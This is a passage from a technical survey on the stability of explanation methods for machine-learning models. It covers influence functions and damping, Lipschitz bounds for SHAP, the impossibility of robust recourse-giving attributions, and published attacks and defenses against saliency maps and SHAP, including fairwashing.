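Computing $H^{-1}g_i$ means solving a linear system, and each eigenvalue of $H$ appears in the solution as a divisor. A small eigenvalue marks a direction in which the loss is nearly flat, so a slight push moves the parameters a long way. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) notes that networks with more parameters than the data can determine have many eigenvalues at or near zero, and then $H$ has no inverse. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) adds that $H$ often has negative eigenvalues when training stops early. The usual remedy is to replace $H$ with the Gauss–Newton matrix $G$, an approximation that has no negative eigenvalues, and to add a damping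 term:

$$-\,g_{\text{test}}^\top (G + \lambda I)^{-1} g_i .$$

Damping is Tikhonov regularization. For a squared-error loss, $G$ has the form $K^\top K$, where $K$ holds the derivatives of the model's outputs on the training examples, and the gradient $g_i$ has the form $K^\top y$. The damped solution $(K^\top K + \lambda I)^{-1}K^\top y$ is the $u$ that minimises $\|Ku - y\|^2 + \lambda\|u\|^2$.

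Damping can stabilize a ranking but make the influence estimates less accurate. Suppose that $G$ has eigenvalues 1 and 0.0001, and that the test gradient is $(1, 0.01)$ in the corresponding directions. Example A has gradient $(1, 0)$ and example B has gradient $(0, 0.02)$. Leaving out the minus sign, A's influence is 1 and B's is $0.0002/0.0001 = 2$, so B ranks first. If the small eigenvalue were 0.0003 instead, B's influence would be 0.67 and A would rank first. With a damping of 0.01, A's influence is 0.99 and B's is 0.02 in both cases, so the ranking is stable. But if the true eigenvalue is 0.0001, the damped estimate of B's influence is about a hundred times too small.

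*Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) reviews earlier experiments in which stronger regularization made influence scores more accurate, while greater network depth or a lack of weight decay made them less accurate. Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters during training, raises the eigenvalues of the true Hessian, so it stabilises the influence scores without biasing them. Damping added only when computing the scores corresponds to a loss that the model was not trained on.

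Other researchers change the method. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) describes averaging the scores over models trained with different random seeds, so that they estimate a property of the training procedure instead of one model. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) avoids inverting the Hessian and reports results comparable to those of the best classical methods.

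*From Behavior to Provenance* (Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of reproducibility. The researchers trained a model for tabular data on 5,000 artificial tasks and scored each task's contribution to the model's performance on real data. They compared the rankings across seeds and other perturbations, using a rank correlation for which 1 means identical order. They also removed the top-ranked 10 percent of tasks, retrained the model and checked whether it lost more accuracy than after removing random tasks. They measured accuracy by ROC-AUC, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

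| Method | Rank correlation between runs | Extra loss compared with random removal |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.85 | 0.008 |
| TracIn | 0.80 | 0.002 |
| TRAK | 0.78 | 0.001 |
| Similarity of representations | 0.70 | −0.005 |

Even with a correlation of 0.85, the top of the list can change considerably between runs. If the scores followed a bivariate normal distribution, a little under 60 percent of the top 5 percent in one run would also be in the top 5 percent of another. Summing the scores of tasks with the same generating mechanism raised the correlation for influence functions to 0.91, much as grouping helps with dependent features.

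The four methods rank in the same order by stability and by faithfulness here, but a moderately stable method can still be useless. TRAK's rankings correlate at 0.78, yet the tasks it picks matter hardly more than random ones. The differences in accuracy are small throughout. When Bouadi and colleagues removed the top-ranked 5 percent of tasks, accuracy fell by 0.013. When they removed a random 5 percent, it fell by 0.002, with a standard deviation of 0.004 over only four random removals.

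### Checks on a computed explanation

A practitioner can start by computing the condition number of $Z^\top W Z$, with the features on a common scale and the sample weights included. The next step can be to compare each eigenvalue $s$ of this matrix with the penalty $\lambda$, because the ridge solution keeps a fraction $s/(s+\lambda)$ of the unpenalized estimate in the corresponding direction. In the loan example with a penalty of 0.1, the fraction is 95 percent for the joint effect of income and savings, but only 9 percent for the difference between them. For a large network, the full Hessian is too big for this calculation, so users of influence functions have to rely more on the other checks.

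Repeating the explanation with about 20 random seeds measures the estimation noise directly. Using four times as many samples should halve the spread. If it does not, a few heavily weighted samples may be dominating the result. The quantity $(\sum\pi)^2/\sum\pi^2$ gives the effective number of samples, which can be close to 1 for LIME with a narrow kernel. For KernelSHAP, *SHAP@k* (2023) notes that the variance of the estimates gives confidence intervals, which show when enough samples have been drawn. Agreement between seeds is not sufficient, because a penalty that overwhelms the data also produces agreement.

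Sweeping the penalty can expose that case. The user recomputes the scores for penalties from very small to very large, in steps of a factor of ten, and looks for a range over which the scores hardly change. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) ran such a sweep of the damping term, from 0.005 to 0.1, on two small image datasets and compared the scores with the results of retraining. The accuracy of its own method was nearly constant over the range, while that of plain influence functions varied somewhat more.

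In the loan example, no such range exists for the separate scores. The score for savings is 0 without a penalty, 0.43 with a penalty of 0.1 and 0.33 with a penalty of 1. But the sum of the two scores falls only from 1.00 to 0.95 as the penalty rises from 0 to 0.1, and the error in the right-hand side does not affect the sum. These samples can support a statement about income and savings together, but not about how much each contributes.

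## Theorems on how stable an explanation can be

With enough samples and a well-conditioned matrix, a program returns the attribution its method defines, but that attribution may still change sharply between nearby inputs. Some theorems bound this change, usually in terms of how smooth the model is. Others show that for certain purposes no attribution method can be stable, even for a very smooth model.

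### How fast the gradient can turn

Dombrowski and colleagues, who introduced β-smoothing, proved a limit of this kind to explain why they had been able to manipulate saliency maps. They consider the set $S$ of all inputs for which the model gives the same output, such as all applicants with a score of exactly 0.5. With $d$ features, $S$ is a surface of $d-1$ dimensions, so with two features it is a curve, like a contour line on a map. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, just as the steepest way up a hill is perpendicular to the contour line. Dombrowski and colleagues keep only the gradient's direction, $n(x) = \nabla f(x)/\|\nabla f(x)\|$, since dividing by the length doesn't affect the relative importance of the features.

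The curvature of a contour line is the rate at which this perpendicular turns as one walks along the line. On a circle of radius $R$ it is $1/R$, so tight bends have high curvature. A surface can bend by different amounts in different directions, and $\lambda_{\max}$ stands for the largest of these curvatures in absolute value. Their Theorem 1 states that for two inputs $p$ and $p_0$ on the same surface,

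$$\|n(p) - n(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\; d_S(p, p_0) \le \beta C\, d_S(p, p_0),$$

where $d_S$ is the length of the shortest path between them that stays on the surface. The first inequality simply adds up the turning along that path. The second holds for networks with softplus units, where $\beta$ is the softplus parameter and $C$ depends on the weights. The theorem assumes that the nearby part of the surface is connected and that the gradient's length never falls below some positive number. The latter matters because the curvature equals the model's second derivative along the surface divided by the length of the gradient. Where the gradient is short, its direction can turn quickly even if the model itself bends very little.

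The lender's $\min(u, v)$ model shows why $\beta$ appears. The model equals $u - \mathrm{ReLU}(u - v)$, and its contour lines are L-shaped, with infinite curvature at the corner. Replacing the ReLU with a softplus rounds the corner and limits the curvature to $\beta/\sqrt{2}$. With $\beta = 10$, the gradient's direction can change by at most 0.014 between two applicants who are 0.002 apart along the contour. With $\beta = 1000$, the limit is 1.41, which is the full distance between $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, so the theorem no longer rules out any change in the gradient's direction.

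Distance along the surface can be much greater than straight-line distance. Two points on opposite arms of a hairpin bend can be a few metres apart but a long walk along the road, and the perpendiculars to the road at those points face in opposite directions. Dombrowski and colleagues give this as one reason two images that look the same can have very different saliency maps.

The theorem covers only the direction of the gradient, and only for inputs with equal outputs. It doesn't limit changes in the rippled line's gradient, which varies between 0 and 2 but never becomes negative. Limiting changes in the whole gradient requires a limit on all the model's second derivatives. If none exceeds $H$ in any direction, the gradient changes by at most $H\|x - x'\|$. For the rippled line, $H$ is 100, which allows the gradient to change by the full 2 within a distance of 0.02.

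### Smooth outputs and methods that remove features

SHAP and similar methods compare the model's outputs with and without certain features. They use no slopes, so a limit on how fast the output changes is enough to keep their scores stable. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, work this out in terms of probabilities, because few neural networks are equally smooth everywhere. A model is probabilistically Lipschitz if, for two random inputs $x$ and $x'$ from the data that lie within a distance $r$ of each other,

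$$\Pr\big(|f(x) - f(x')| \le L\,\|x - x'\|\big) \ge 1 - \alpha .$$

So the output may change faster than $L$ allows, but only for a fraction $\alpha$ of nearby pairs. Khan and colleagues similarly define the astuteness of an explainer as the probability that the attributions of two nearby inputs differ by at most $\lambda\|x - x'\|$. They derive it from the model's smoothness.

The argument is short when $\alpha = 0$ and the model is $L$-Lipschitz everywhere. A SHAP score averages differences between two outputs. Moving from $x$ to $x'$ changes each of the two outputs by at most $L\|x - x'\|$, so it changes the score by at most twice that. For the vector of all $d$ scores, this gives

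$$\lambda = 2\sqrt{d}\,L .$$

The same constant holds for methods that remove one feature at a time. For RISE, which averages the model's output over random sets that include the feature, the constant is $\sqrt{d}\,L$.

On the $\min$ model, $L = 1$ and $d = 2$, so the SHAP scores of the two applicants on either side of the kink can differ by at most 0.0057. With a single background case of $(0, 0)$, the scores are $(0.2495, 0.2495)$ and $(0.25, 0.25)$, a difference of 0.0007. The plain gradient changes by 1.41 between the same two applicants. The slope changes abruptly at the kink while the output hardly changes, so the kink destabilizes the gradient but not the SHAP scores. However, neither applicant can tell from the SHAP scores which of the two sub-scores is holding them back.

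For $\alpha > 0$, the guarantee can fail because these methods evaluate the model on masked inputs, in which some features are set to zero, and such inputs may never occur in the data. Suppose every real applicant has an income of at least 1, and the model is constant for all of them but oscillates with savings wherever income is 0. The model is smooth over real applicants, but its score for income oscillates with savings. For SHAP, Khan and colleagues also assume that masked inputs are rare, which doesn't rule out this model. They state that methods removing one feature at a time need no extra assumption, but the example contradicts this too. The result is safe if the model is also smooth on masked inputs.

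The limit also grows with the number of features. A linear model's SHAP scores change at a rate of at most $L$, but the theorem's limit is about $9L$ with 20 features and $776L$ with the 150,528 values of a photograph. In tests with four classifiers, seven datasets and three explainers, the measured astuteness was always above the predicted minimum, often far above it. Khan and colleagues say the bound could be tighter. They set $r$ to the median distance between training points, so about half of all pairs counted as "nearby".

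They also trained the same four-layer network with a strong constraint on its Lipschitz constant, a weak one, and none. The more constrained the network, the smaller the $\lambda$ at which astuteness reached 1. This fits the theorem, but part of the improvement may come from the scale of the model's output. Multiplying the output by 0.1 divides all the SHAP scores by ten, which raises astuteness at any given $\lambda$ even though the scores change just as much relative to their size.

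In *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) derive upper bounds on how much the attributions from any removal-based method can change when the input or the model changes. They too report that a smoother model gives more robust attributions.

### What a bound says about the cause

In *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, Tan and Tian (2023) prove that a model's robustness determines how robust its explanations are, so a robust model has robust explanations "for free". For other models, they combine the model with a kernel, which takes a weighted average over nearby inputs, and prove that this makes the explanations strictly more robust. They also show that an explanation may become less faithful as it becomes more robust, with a proof for SmoothGrad and experiments on six methods and four network architectures.

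Both results depend on how robustness and faithfulness are defined. For gradient methods, a robust model must also have a robust gradient, as the $\min$ model showed. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) points out that Tan and Tian's measure of faithfulness amounts to matching the gradient when the perturbations are Gaussian and the distance is Euclidean. By that measure, SmoothGrad is less faithful than the plain gradient on the rippled line, although it is more faithful if the target is the trend. Smoothing does not change the gradient of a linear model, so it does not reduce faithfulness.

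An upper bound helps with diagnosis because it limits how much of an observed change the model can account for. Suppose the exact attribution can change by at most $B$ between two inputs, and a program returns two attributions that differ by $D > B$. The errors in the two results then differ by at least $D - B$, so at least one result is wrong by $(D - B)/2$ or more. For the two applicants of the $\min$ model and $\sigma = 0.05$, $B$ was 0.032. If SmoothGrad is run once for each applicant, with 50 fresh samples per run, and the results differ by 0.2, at least 0.168 of the difference is estimation noise and at least one attribution is off by at least 0.084.

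Yeh and colleagues prove a similar result in an appendix to *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019). If an explanation is much more sensitive than the model, its worst unfaithfulness in a small neighbourhood of the input is at least as large as the difference between the two sensitivities. Such an explanation must therefore describe the model badly somewhere near the input.

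Khan and colleagues mention a method for which no bound of this type holds. LIME for tabular data can sort each feature's values into bins before it explains a prediction. Two applicants in the same bins then get the same explanation, while two who are arbitrarily close but fall on opposite sides of a bin's edge may get completely different ones. This can happen however smooth the model is, so the instability comes from the method.

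Only a change that exceeds the bound is evidence against the method. A change within the bound may come from the model, the method or both, and a looser bound leaves more changes ambiguous. Comparing sampled pairs of inputs can't establish a network's Lipschitz constant $L$, because the network may be steepest between the samples. An analyst who underestimates $L$ in this way may blame the method for a change that the model caused.

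Some models, such as decision trees, allow no bound because their output jumps at every split, so no finite $L$ exists there. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves that no locally faithful explanation can be stable at such a jump. "Locally faithful" here means only that inputs whose outputs differ greatly do not get nearly identical attributions.

### Explanations that point to a better outcome

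Smoothness has been enough for stability so far, but it is not enough if the explanation is also meant to provide recourse, which means helping people change the model's decision about them. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, treat an attribution as a direction in which to change the input, so a positive score for income means "raise your income" and a negative one means "lower it".

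In their definition, a user with features $x$ can move by a distance of at most $\delta$, perhaps under further constraints, such as being unable to change their age. $T(x)$ is the set of reachable inputs $y$ that would satisfy the user. An attribution method $\varphi$ is recourse sensitive if, wherever $T(x)$ is not empty,

$$\varphi(x) = a\,(y - x) \quad \text{for some } a > 0 \text{ and some } y \in T(x).$$

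This requirement is very weak. The attribution can have any length and point to any satisfactory $y$, and where the user cannot succeed, it can take any value.

For stability, Fokkema and colleagues require only that $\varphi(x)$ be continuous, meaning that it has no jumps. Sarpong and Commey note that continuity is strictly weaker than Lipschitz stability, which the bounds above guarantee. A theorem that rules out continuity therefore rules out Lipschitz stability too.

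An attribution can easily have either property alone. A constant attribution is continuous, and the change that leads to the nearest satisfactory input is recourse sensitive. The following example shows that the two properties can be incompatible. The model $f(x) = x^2 - 1$ has one feature and accepts a user when $f(x) \ge 0$, that is, when $x \le -1$ or $x \ge 1$. The user can change $x$ by at most 1.

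At $x = 0.05$, the user can reach $1$, which is 0.95 away, but not $-1$, which is 1.05 away. The attribution must therefore be positive there and, by the same argument, at every $x$ between 0 and 1. At $x = -0.05$, only a move to the left succeeds, so the attribution must be negative there and at every $x$ between $-1$ and 0. A continuous function that is negative on one side of 0 and positive on the other must equal zero at 0. But the user at 0 can reach both $-1$ and $1$, so the attribution there cannot be zero. No attribution method can therefore be both continuous and recourse sensitive for this model.

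Known methods fail on it in different ways:

| Attribution | $x = -0.05$ | $x = 0$ | $x = 0.05$ | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | No direction at 0 |
| SmoothGrad, any $\sigma$ | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | No direction at 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline 0 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.0025 | Wrong direction left of 0, none at 0 |
| Change to the nearest accepted input | −0.95 | −1 or 1 | 0.95 | Jumps at 0 |

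The gradient's failure at a single point can mislead users. With 50 random samples and $\sigma = 0.2$, SmoothGrad gives the user at 0.05 the wrong direction in about 4 percent of runs.

The jump in the last row is in the target quantity itself, the best change for this user, which depends on the model's behaviour about one unit away. Nothing here is sampled and every figure in that row is exact, so the jump is neither estimation noise nor a numerical fault. The model is a smooth parabola. Its output is the same at $-0.05$ and $0.05$, and its gradient differs by only 0.2 between them. The model $0.01(x^2 - 1)$ is a hundred times flatter, accepts the same users and has the same jump. This doesn't conflict with Dombrowski and colleagues' theorem, because the gradient vanishes at 0 and no path of constant output connects the two users.

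Smoothing doesn't solve the problem either. Averaging the correct advice over nearby users gives a continuous attribution, and the proof shows that every continuous attribution fails for some user. This one fails at 0, where advice to go left and advice to go right cancel out.

### When the conflict arises

The general theorem covers any distance $\delta$ and any required level of utility. It makes three assumptions:

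- The user's utility depends only on the model's outputs before and after the move.
- There is some output that leaves the user unsatisfied as things stand, and another output that would satisfy them.
- The possible inputs include a straight segment longer than $\delta$ along which the user is free to move.

The user may be able to change all features, only a few at a time, or only in certain directions. Under these assumptions, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method is both continuous and recourse sensitive. The proof builds a model that is flat in the middle and reaches the satisfactory value on either side, then applies much the same argument as for the parabola.

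The theorem concerns only some models. If a user wants a favourable classification and faces no constraints, the conflict disappears whenever the set of accepted inputs is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The nearest accepted input is then always unique, and the change that leads to it varies continuously. This covers every linear classifier. For the parabola, the nearest accepted input can switch because the accepted inputs form two separate pieces.

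For a single feature, Fokkema and colleagues give an exact condition for when the two properties conflict. It compares the users who can succeed by moving left with those who can succeed by moving right or staying put. For the parabola, the conflict also depends on $\delta$, the distance users can move. If $\delta$ is less than 1, users near 0 cannot succeed, so the attribution may pass through zero there. If $\delta$ is 2 or more, all users can succeed by moving right, so a constant positive attribution works. The two properties are incompatible only when $1 \le \delta < 2$.

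Fokkema and colleagues expect the problem in most non-trivial models, since adding one quadratic feature to a linear model can be enough to cause it. Their practical example is a website that rejects profile pictures with too little contrast. The model squares the difference between the average brightness of the person and that of the background. If the two are equally bright, the user could lighten or darken the background to increase the contrast, as in the parabola example. On such a picture, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and LIME with its default image patches gave every pixel a score of zero. LIME with one patch for the person and another for the background gave all pixels a large positive score, and SHAP gave them all a tiny negative score. Making the whole picture lighter or darker doesn't change the contrast, so none of these maps helps the user.

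### Ways out

One response is to accept the jumps, because exact ties between two nearest accepted inputs are rare. In classification without constraints, the inputs with such a tie have zero volume. Fokkema and colleagues find this response unsatisfactory because users near any jump could find somebody almost identical who got very different advice, and in extreme cases every user is near a jump. Restricting lenders and others to models without ties would remove the jumps, but it would leave them with little beyond linear models.

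Fokkema and colleagues prefer to change the content of the explanation, which might use more abstract features in which the model is linear. For the parabola, one such feature is $z = x^2$, and the advice "increase $z$" is correct for every rejected user. For the profile pictures, the advice would be "increase the contrast". The user then has to work out how to do that.

Another option, which they offer as a preliminary idea, is to give a set of attributions instead of a single one. At $x = 0$ the set would contain both left and right, so there would be no need to choose between them. Whether this removes the jump in the example depends on what the set lists. If it lists only the moves within the user's reach, it still jumps from "left" at $-0.05$ to "right" at $0.05$. If it lists the changes needed to reach both accepted regions, whatever their size, it is $\{-0.95, 1.05\}$ for the user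 at $-0.05$ and $\{-1.05, 0.95\}$ for the user at $0.05$, so each entry differs by only 0.1. The explanation then doesn't depend on the sharp cut-off at $\delta$, and the user decides which change is feasible.

*The Attribution Impossibility* shows that a similar choice arises when the model is retrained. Retraining can reverse the order of two strongly correlated features, so a ranking that is faithful to each model must change with it. A ranking that does not change must misdescribe some of the models or leave the two features tied. The paper includes a proof checked by the computer program Lean. It recommends averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties. This works for describing a training procedure, but an applicant usually faces one model, which may well use one feature much more than the other.

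### Stable scores and the model's local behaviour

Even where an attribution is stable, a user may not be able to tell from it which way the model's output will move. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* proves this for complete and linear methods such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Pick any behaviour of the model in one feature near the input, and any number as that feature's score. If the model class is rich enough to include piecewise linear functions, and the baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood in question, some model has both that behaviour and that score. (*The Attribution Impossibility* describes the result as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. They do coexist, in SHAP and Integrated Gradients among others.)

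With one feature and a baseline of 0, the score is $f(x) - f(0)$. Two models can both output 0 at $x = 0$ and 0.5 at $x = 1$, but have slopes of $0.1$ and $-0.1$ near $x = 1$. Both give the feature a score of 0.5 at $x = 1$, and in both the score changes by only 0.001 when $x$ changes by 0.01. The scores are equally stable, but a user who takes the positive score as advice to increase $x$ will raise the output of one model and lower the output of the other. With a single feature, stability shows that the output is nearly flat, but not whether it is rising or falling.

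So in the worst case, any rule for deciding from such a score whether the output rises or falls is no better than guessing. Its success rates on some rising model and some falling model add up to at most 100 percent, the same total as a coin flip. Real networks may not be worst cases, but the paper also proves that for the simple models $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, $x = 1$ and a suitable baseline, the sign of the score is wrong at least a quarter of the time.

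For the paper's experiments, researchers trained ten networks on each of eight datasets of tables and images. For 20 test inputs per dataset, they checked whether raising or lowering a feature by up to 10 percent of its range increased the output more on average. SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted this about as well as chance. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better on simple tables, but all five methods were close to chance on images. The gradient is guaranteed to answer a narrower question reliably, which is whether a model responds to a feature or barely does within a small enough neighbourhood.

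For anything larger, the paper recommends querying the model directly. On the parabola, two queries are enough for the user at 0.05. Moving right by 1 gives $f(1.05) = 0.1025$, which the model accepts, and moving left by 1 gives $f(-0.95) = -0.0975$, which it rejects.

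## Attack experiments on explanations

An attack on an explanation searches for the small change that moves the attribution furthest. Any movement it finds shows that the worst case is at least that large, while the theorems in the previous section give an upper bound. A failed search proves much less, because a better one might have succeeded.

Ordinary adversarial attacks change a classifier's answer with a barely visible change to the input. An attack on an explanation leaves the answer alone. In the version that Ghorbani and colleagues introduced in 2017, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

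$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(A(x),\, A(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{with } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \text{ and the same predicted class.}$$

Here $A$ is the attribution, $D$ measures how much two attributions differ, and no pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$. Because the predicted class is fixed, a change in the explanation cannot be due to a change in the class. But the model's gradient can still change, so a successful attack alone does not show whether the instability comes from the model or the attribution method.

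### Attacks on the input

Ghorbani and colleagues attacked the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference image. They used 512 ImageNet photographs that a small convolutional network had classified correctly. One attack lowered the scores of the most important pixels, and another moved the map's centre of mass. Both changed the maps far more than random noise of the same size. A third attack raised the scores in a chosen region. In one example, the network still classified the image as a trailer truck, but all three methods highlighted a cloud above the truck. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three to attack.

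They also attacked influence functions, using a network that distinguishes roses from sunflowers. After changes of at most 8 brightness levels, on average only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five.

They explain these results by noting that a small change $\delta$ in the input alters the gradient by about $H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of the model's second derivatives. For a model with a single unit, $g(w \cdot x)$, every score changes by the same proportion, $(w \cdot \delta)\,g''/g'$. The attacker's best choice is $\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, which makes $w \cdot \delta$ equal to $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. For weights of a fixed overall length, this sum tends to grow with the number of features, so images are especially vulnerable. However, the experiments divide each map by its total, so changing every score by the same proportion leaves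 the normalised map unchanged. Moving importance from one pixel to another requires at least two units with different weights.

Dombrowski and colleagues went further in 2019 and made the explanation match a map of their choice. Given a target map $t$, they used gradient descent to find an image $x'$ that minimises

$$\|A(x') - t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|f(x') - f(x)\|^2 ,$$

where $f$ stands for the network's whole vector of outputs. The first term pulls the explanation towards the target, and the second holds the outputs in place. Descending on the first term requires the derivative of the attribution, which for the plain gradient means the network's second derivatives. In a ReLU network these are zero almost everywhere, so the search would get no guidance. They therefore ran it on a copy of the network with softplus units, usually raising $\beta$ from 10 to 100 along the way, and then tested the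 finished image on the original ReLU network.

The main experiment used VGG-16 (an image classifier), six explanation methods and 100 random ImageNet images per method. The attack aimed to alter each image so that its explanation map matched that of a second photograph. For example, a picture of a dog received the explanation of a picture of a cat. The manipulated maps closely resembled their targets under all six methods. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the vector of class probabilities was around 0.001. Three other architectures gave comparable results.

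The two-feature ripple model from earlier, $f = (x_1 + x_2)/2 + 0.01\sin\big(100(x_1 - x_2)\big)$, can be attacked by hand. At $(1, 1)$ its output is 1 and its gradient is $(1.5, -0.5)$. At $(1.0157, 0.9843)$ the output is still 1, but the gradient is $(-0.5, 1.5)$. Both gradients are exact. A gradient that changes while the output stays constant is evidence of curvature, and the attribution may be faithful at both points. Ghorbani and colleagues likewise argue that the saliency map correctly shows the network's sensitivity at both the original and perturbed images, and that the network itself is fragile.

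That settles the matter only if the target is the exact gradient. Dombrowski and colleagues found that smoothing the explanation of a manipulated image, either by lowering $\beta$ or by raising the noise level in SmoothGrad, restored the original map. In the ripple example, SmoothGrad with $\sigma = 0.03$ gives almost exactly $(0.5, 0.5)$ at both points. So the attack seems to exploit fine detail in the network while leaving the broader trend mostly unchanged. If so, the plain gradient is ill-conditioned for a user who wants the trend.

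An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map directly. Dombrowski and colleagues also tried this, and the smoothed maps ended up much less like the target than unsmoothed ones did, even though the images were changed as much or slightly more. This agrees with their curvature bound, which limits the map's movement more tightly for smaller $\beta$ but never to zero.

### Attacks on the model

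A lender who wants to hide something can choose a different model instead of altering the applications. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) prove in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* that choosing the model gives almost complete control over gradient explanations.

Their theorem assumes that real data occupy only a thin surface of $d$ dimensions within the $D$-dimensional space of possible inputs. With suitable coordinates, every real input near a given point has $x_{d+1} = \dots = x_D = 0$. The manipulated model is then

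$$\tilde f(x) = f(x_1, \dots, x_d) + \sum_{i=d+1}^{D} v_i\, x_i ,$$

where the $v_i$ are arbitrary and may vary along the surface. On real data the extra terms are zero, so the two models have the same outputs and the same test error. But the slope of $\tilde f$ in direction $i$ is $v_i$, which the manipulator sets to match a target map. Only the $d$ slopes along the surface are out of reach. If no component of either map exceeds 0.5 in size, the mean squared difference between the explanation and the target is at most $d/D$.

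This bound is weaker than it seems. For images of 784 pixels and data of 20 dimensions, it allows a mean squared difference of 0.026. A target with 50 pixels at 0.5 and the rest at zero differs from a blank map by only 0.016, so experiments are needed to show whether the manipulated maps look like their targets.

Anders and colleagues trained such models on three sets of small images (handwritten digits, clothing, and the CIFAR10 photographs), with a target map in the shape of the number 42. The training penalised outputs that differed from the original model's and explanations that differed from the target map. The new explanations scored about 0.8 against the target on a structural similarity index (SSIM), where identical pictures score 1. Accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent. The manipulation also worked on test images not used in training, and a single manipulated model worked against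 the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and Integrated Gradients.

Their loan example shows the mechanism more plainly. A bank computes $0.9 \times \text{gender} + 0.1 \times \text{income}$, with gender coded as 1 for men and $-1$ for women, and converts the result into a probability. The gradient before that conversion is $(0.9, 0.1)$, which shows the discrimination. The bank then adds taxes paid as a third feature. Every applicant pays 40 percent of their income in taxes, so $0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{taxes}$ is always zero, and the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity without changing any decision. The gradient becomes $(0.9, 400.1, -1000)$, and gender looks negligible.

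This is non-identifiability, as with the yearly and monthly incomes or the function added to every logit. Smoothing doesn't help in this case either. The explanation is faithful to the new model, whose output would jump if someone's income rose while their taxes stayed fixed. But no applicant's income can change that way, so the decisions on real applicants don't determine the model's slopes.

Anders and colleagues propose projecting the gradient onto the directions in which real data vary. In the bank example, income and taxes can only change together, and the projection gives $(0.9, 0.086, 0.034)$ for both the original and the manipulated model. Adding the scores of dependent features also works here. For a man with an income of 1, multiplying each slope in the manipulated model by the feature's value gives 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and $-400$ for taxes. The income and tax scores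 add up to 0.1, the same as in the original model.

For images, the surface isn't known exactly. Anders and colleagues estimated its directions for digits and clothing from each image's nearest neighbours in the training set. The CIFAR10 photographs were too sparse for that, so they trained an additional network to estimate the surface, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. They describe the task as computationally demanding and challenging for collections like ImageNet. The projected explanations were considerably harder to manipulate, even when the manipulator trained against them. They were also less speckled, which Anders and colleagues attribute to the projection removing slopes off the surface that training leaves essentially random. If that is right, models that nobody has manipulated have the same weakness.

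### Does the cause matter to the user?

On a blunter reading, an explanation that a lender can steer at will is unfit for use, and an applicant gains nothing from learning that the gradient was technically correct. Anders and colleagues conclude that the common methods should not serve as proof that a decision process is fair. Ghorbani and colleagues describe a doctor who relies on a saliency map to choose a biopsy site, and who would be just as badly misled whether the network or the method was at fault.

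This reading seems right when an interested party offers an explanation as proof, but it goes too far as a general rule for rejecting methods, because some explanations should change under attack. *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers* (2026) tests a map designed to track what the classifier is locally sensitive to. Under attacks on the classifier's decision, this map changed more than those of the competing methods, as one would expect if it works. The paper cautions that such a change measures sensitivity to that particular attack and is not, on its own, evidence about faithfulness.

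The right repair also depends on the cause. Smoothing fixes the ripple but not the bank. Projection fixes the bank, but it would not fix the ripple if real inputs varied in both features.

### Attacks on methods that remove features

LIME and SHAP use no gradients, but they query the model on unrealistic inputs, and a model can be designed to behave differently on those inputs. Lin and colleagues note that earlier attacks used this to hide a model's reliance on sensitive features from both methods. Their theorems show that a method's protection against such manipulation depends on how it fills in the features it removes.

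For SHAP, with a model that is $L$-Lipschitz and whose outputs never exceed $B$ in size, they prove two limits:

| How SHAP fills in missing features | Limit when the input moves by $r$ | Limit when the model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline or background cases (marginal) | $2\sqrt{d}\,L\,r$ | $2\sqrt{d}$ × largest change in output on any input |
| Values typical of similar people (conditional) | $2\sqrt{d}\,(L + 2BM)\,r$ | $2\sqrt{d}$ × largest change in output on real data |

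The number $M$ measures how quickly the likely values of the missing features shift as the known ones change. The conditional version therefore has a weaker guarantee against changes to the input and a stronger guarantee against changes to the model.

The bank example illustrates both. Suppose half the applicants are men, gender and income are unrelated, and SHAP explains the score before the bank turns it into a probability. For a man whose income is one unit above average, marginal SHAP on the manipulated model gives 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and $-400$ for taxes. Conditional SHAP gives 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the same values as for the unmanipulated model. These conditional scores change slowly between nearby inputs, but the theorem can't guarantee this, because income determines taxes completely and so no finite $M$ exists. Lin and colleagues concede that their worst-case bounds are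 often far too cautious.

In experiments on wine-quality data and handwritten digits, the Shapley values of networks trained with stronger weight decay changed less when the input changed.

### Training a model for stable attributions

If the model's curvature is the problem, one can train a model that has less of it where it matters. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, add a penalty to the usual training loss $\ell$:

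$$\ell(x) + \lambda \max_{\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon} \big\|\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x, x')\big\|_1 .$$

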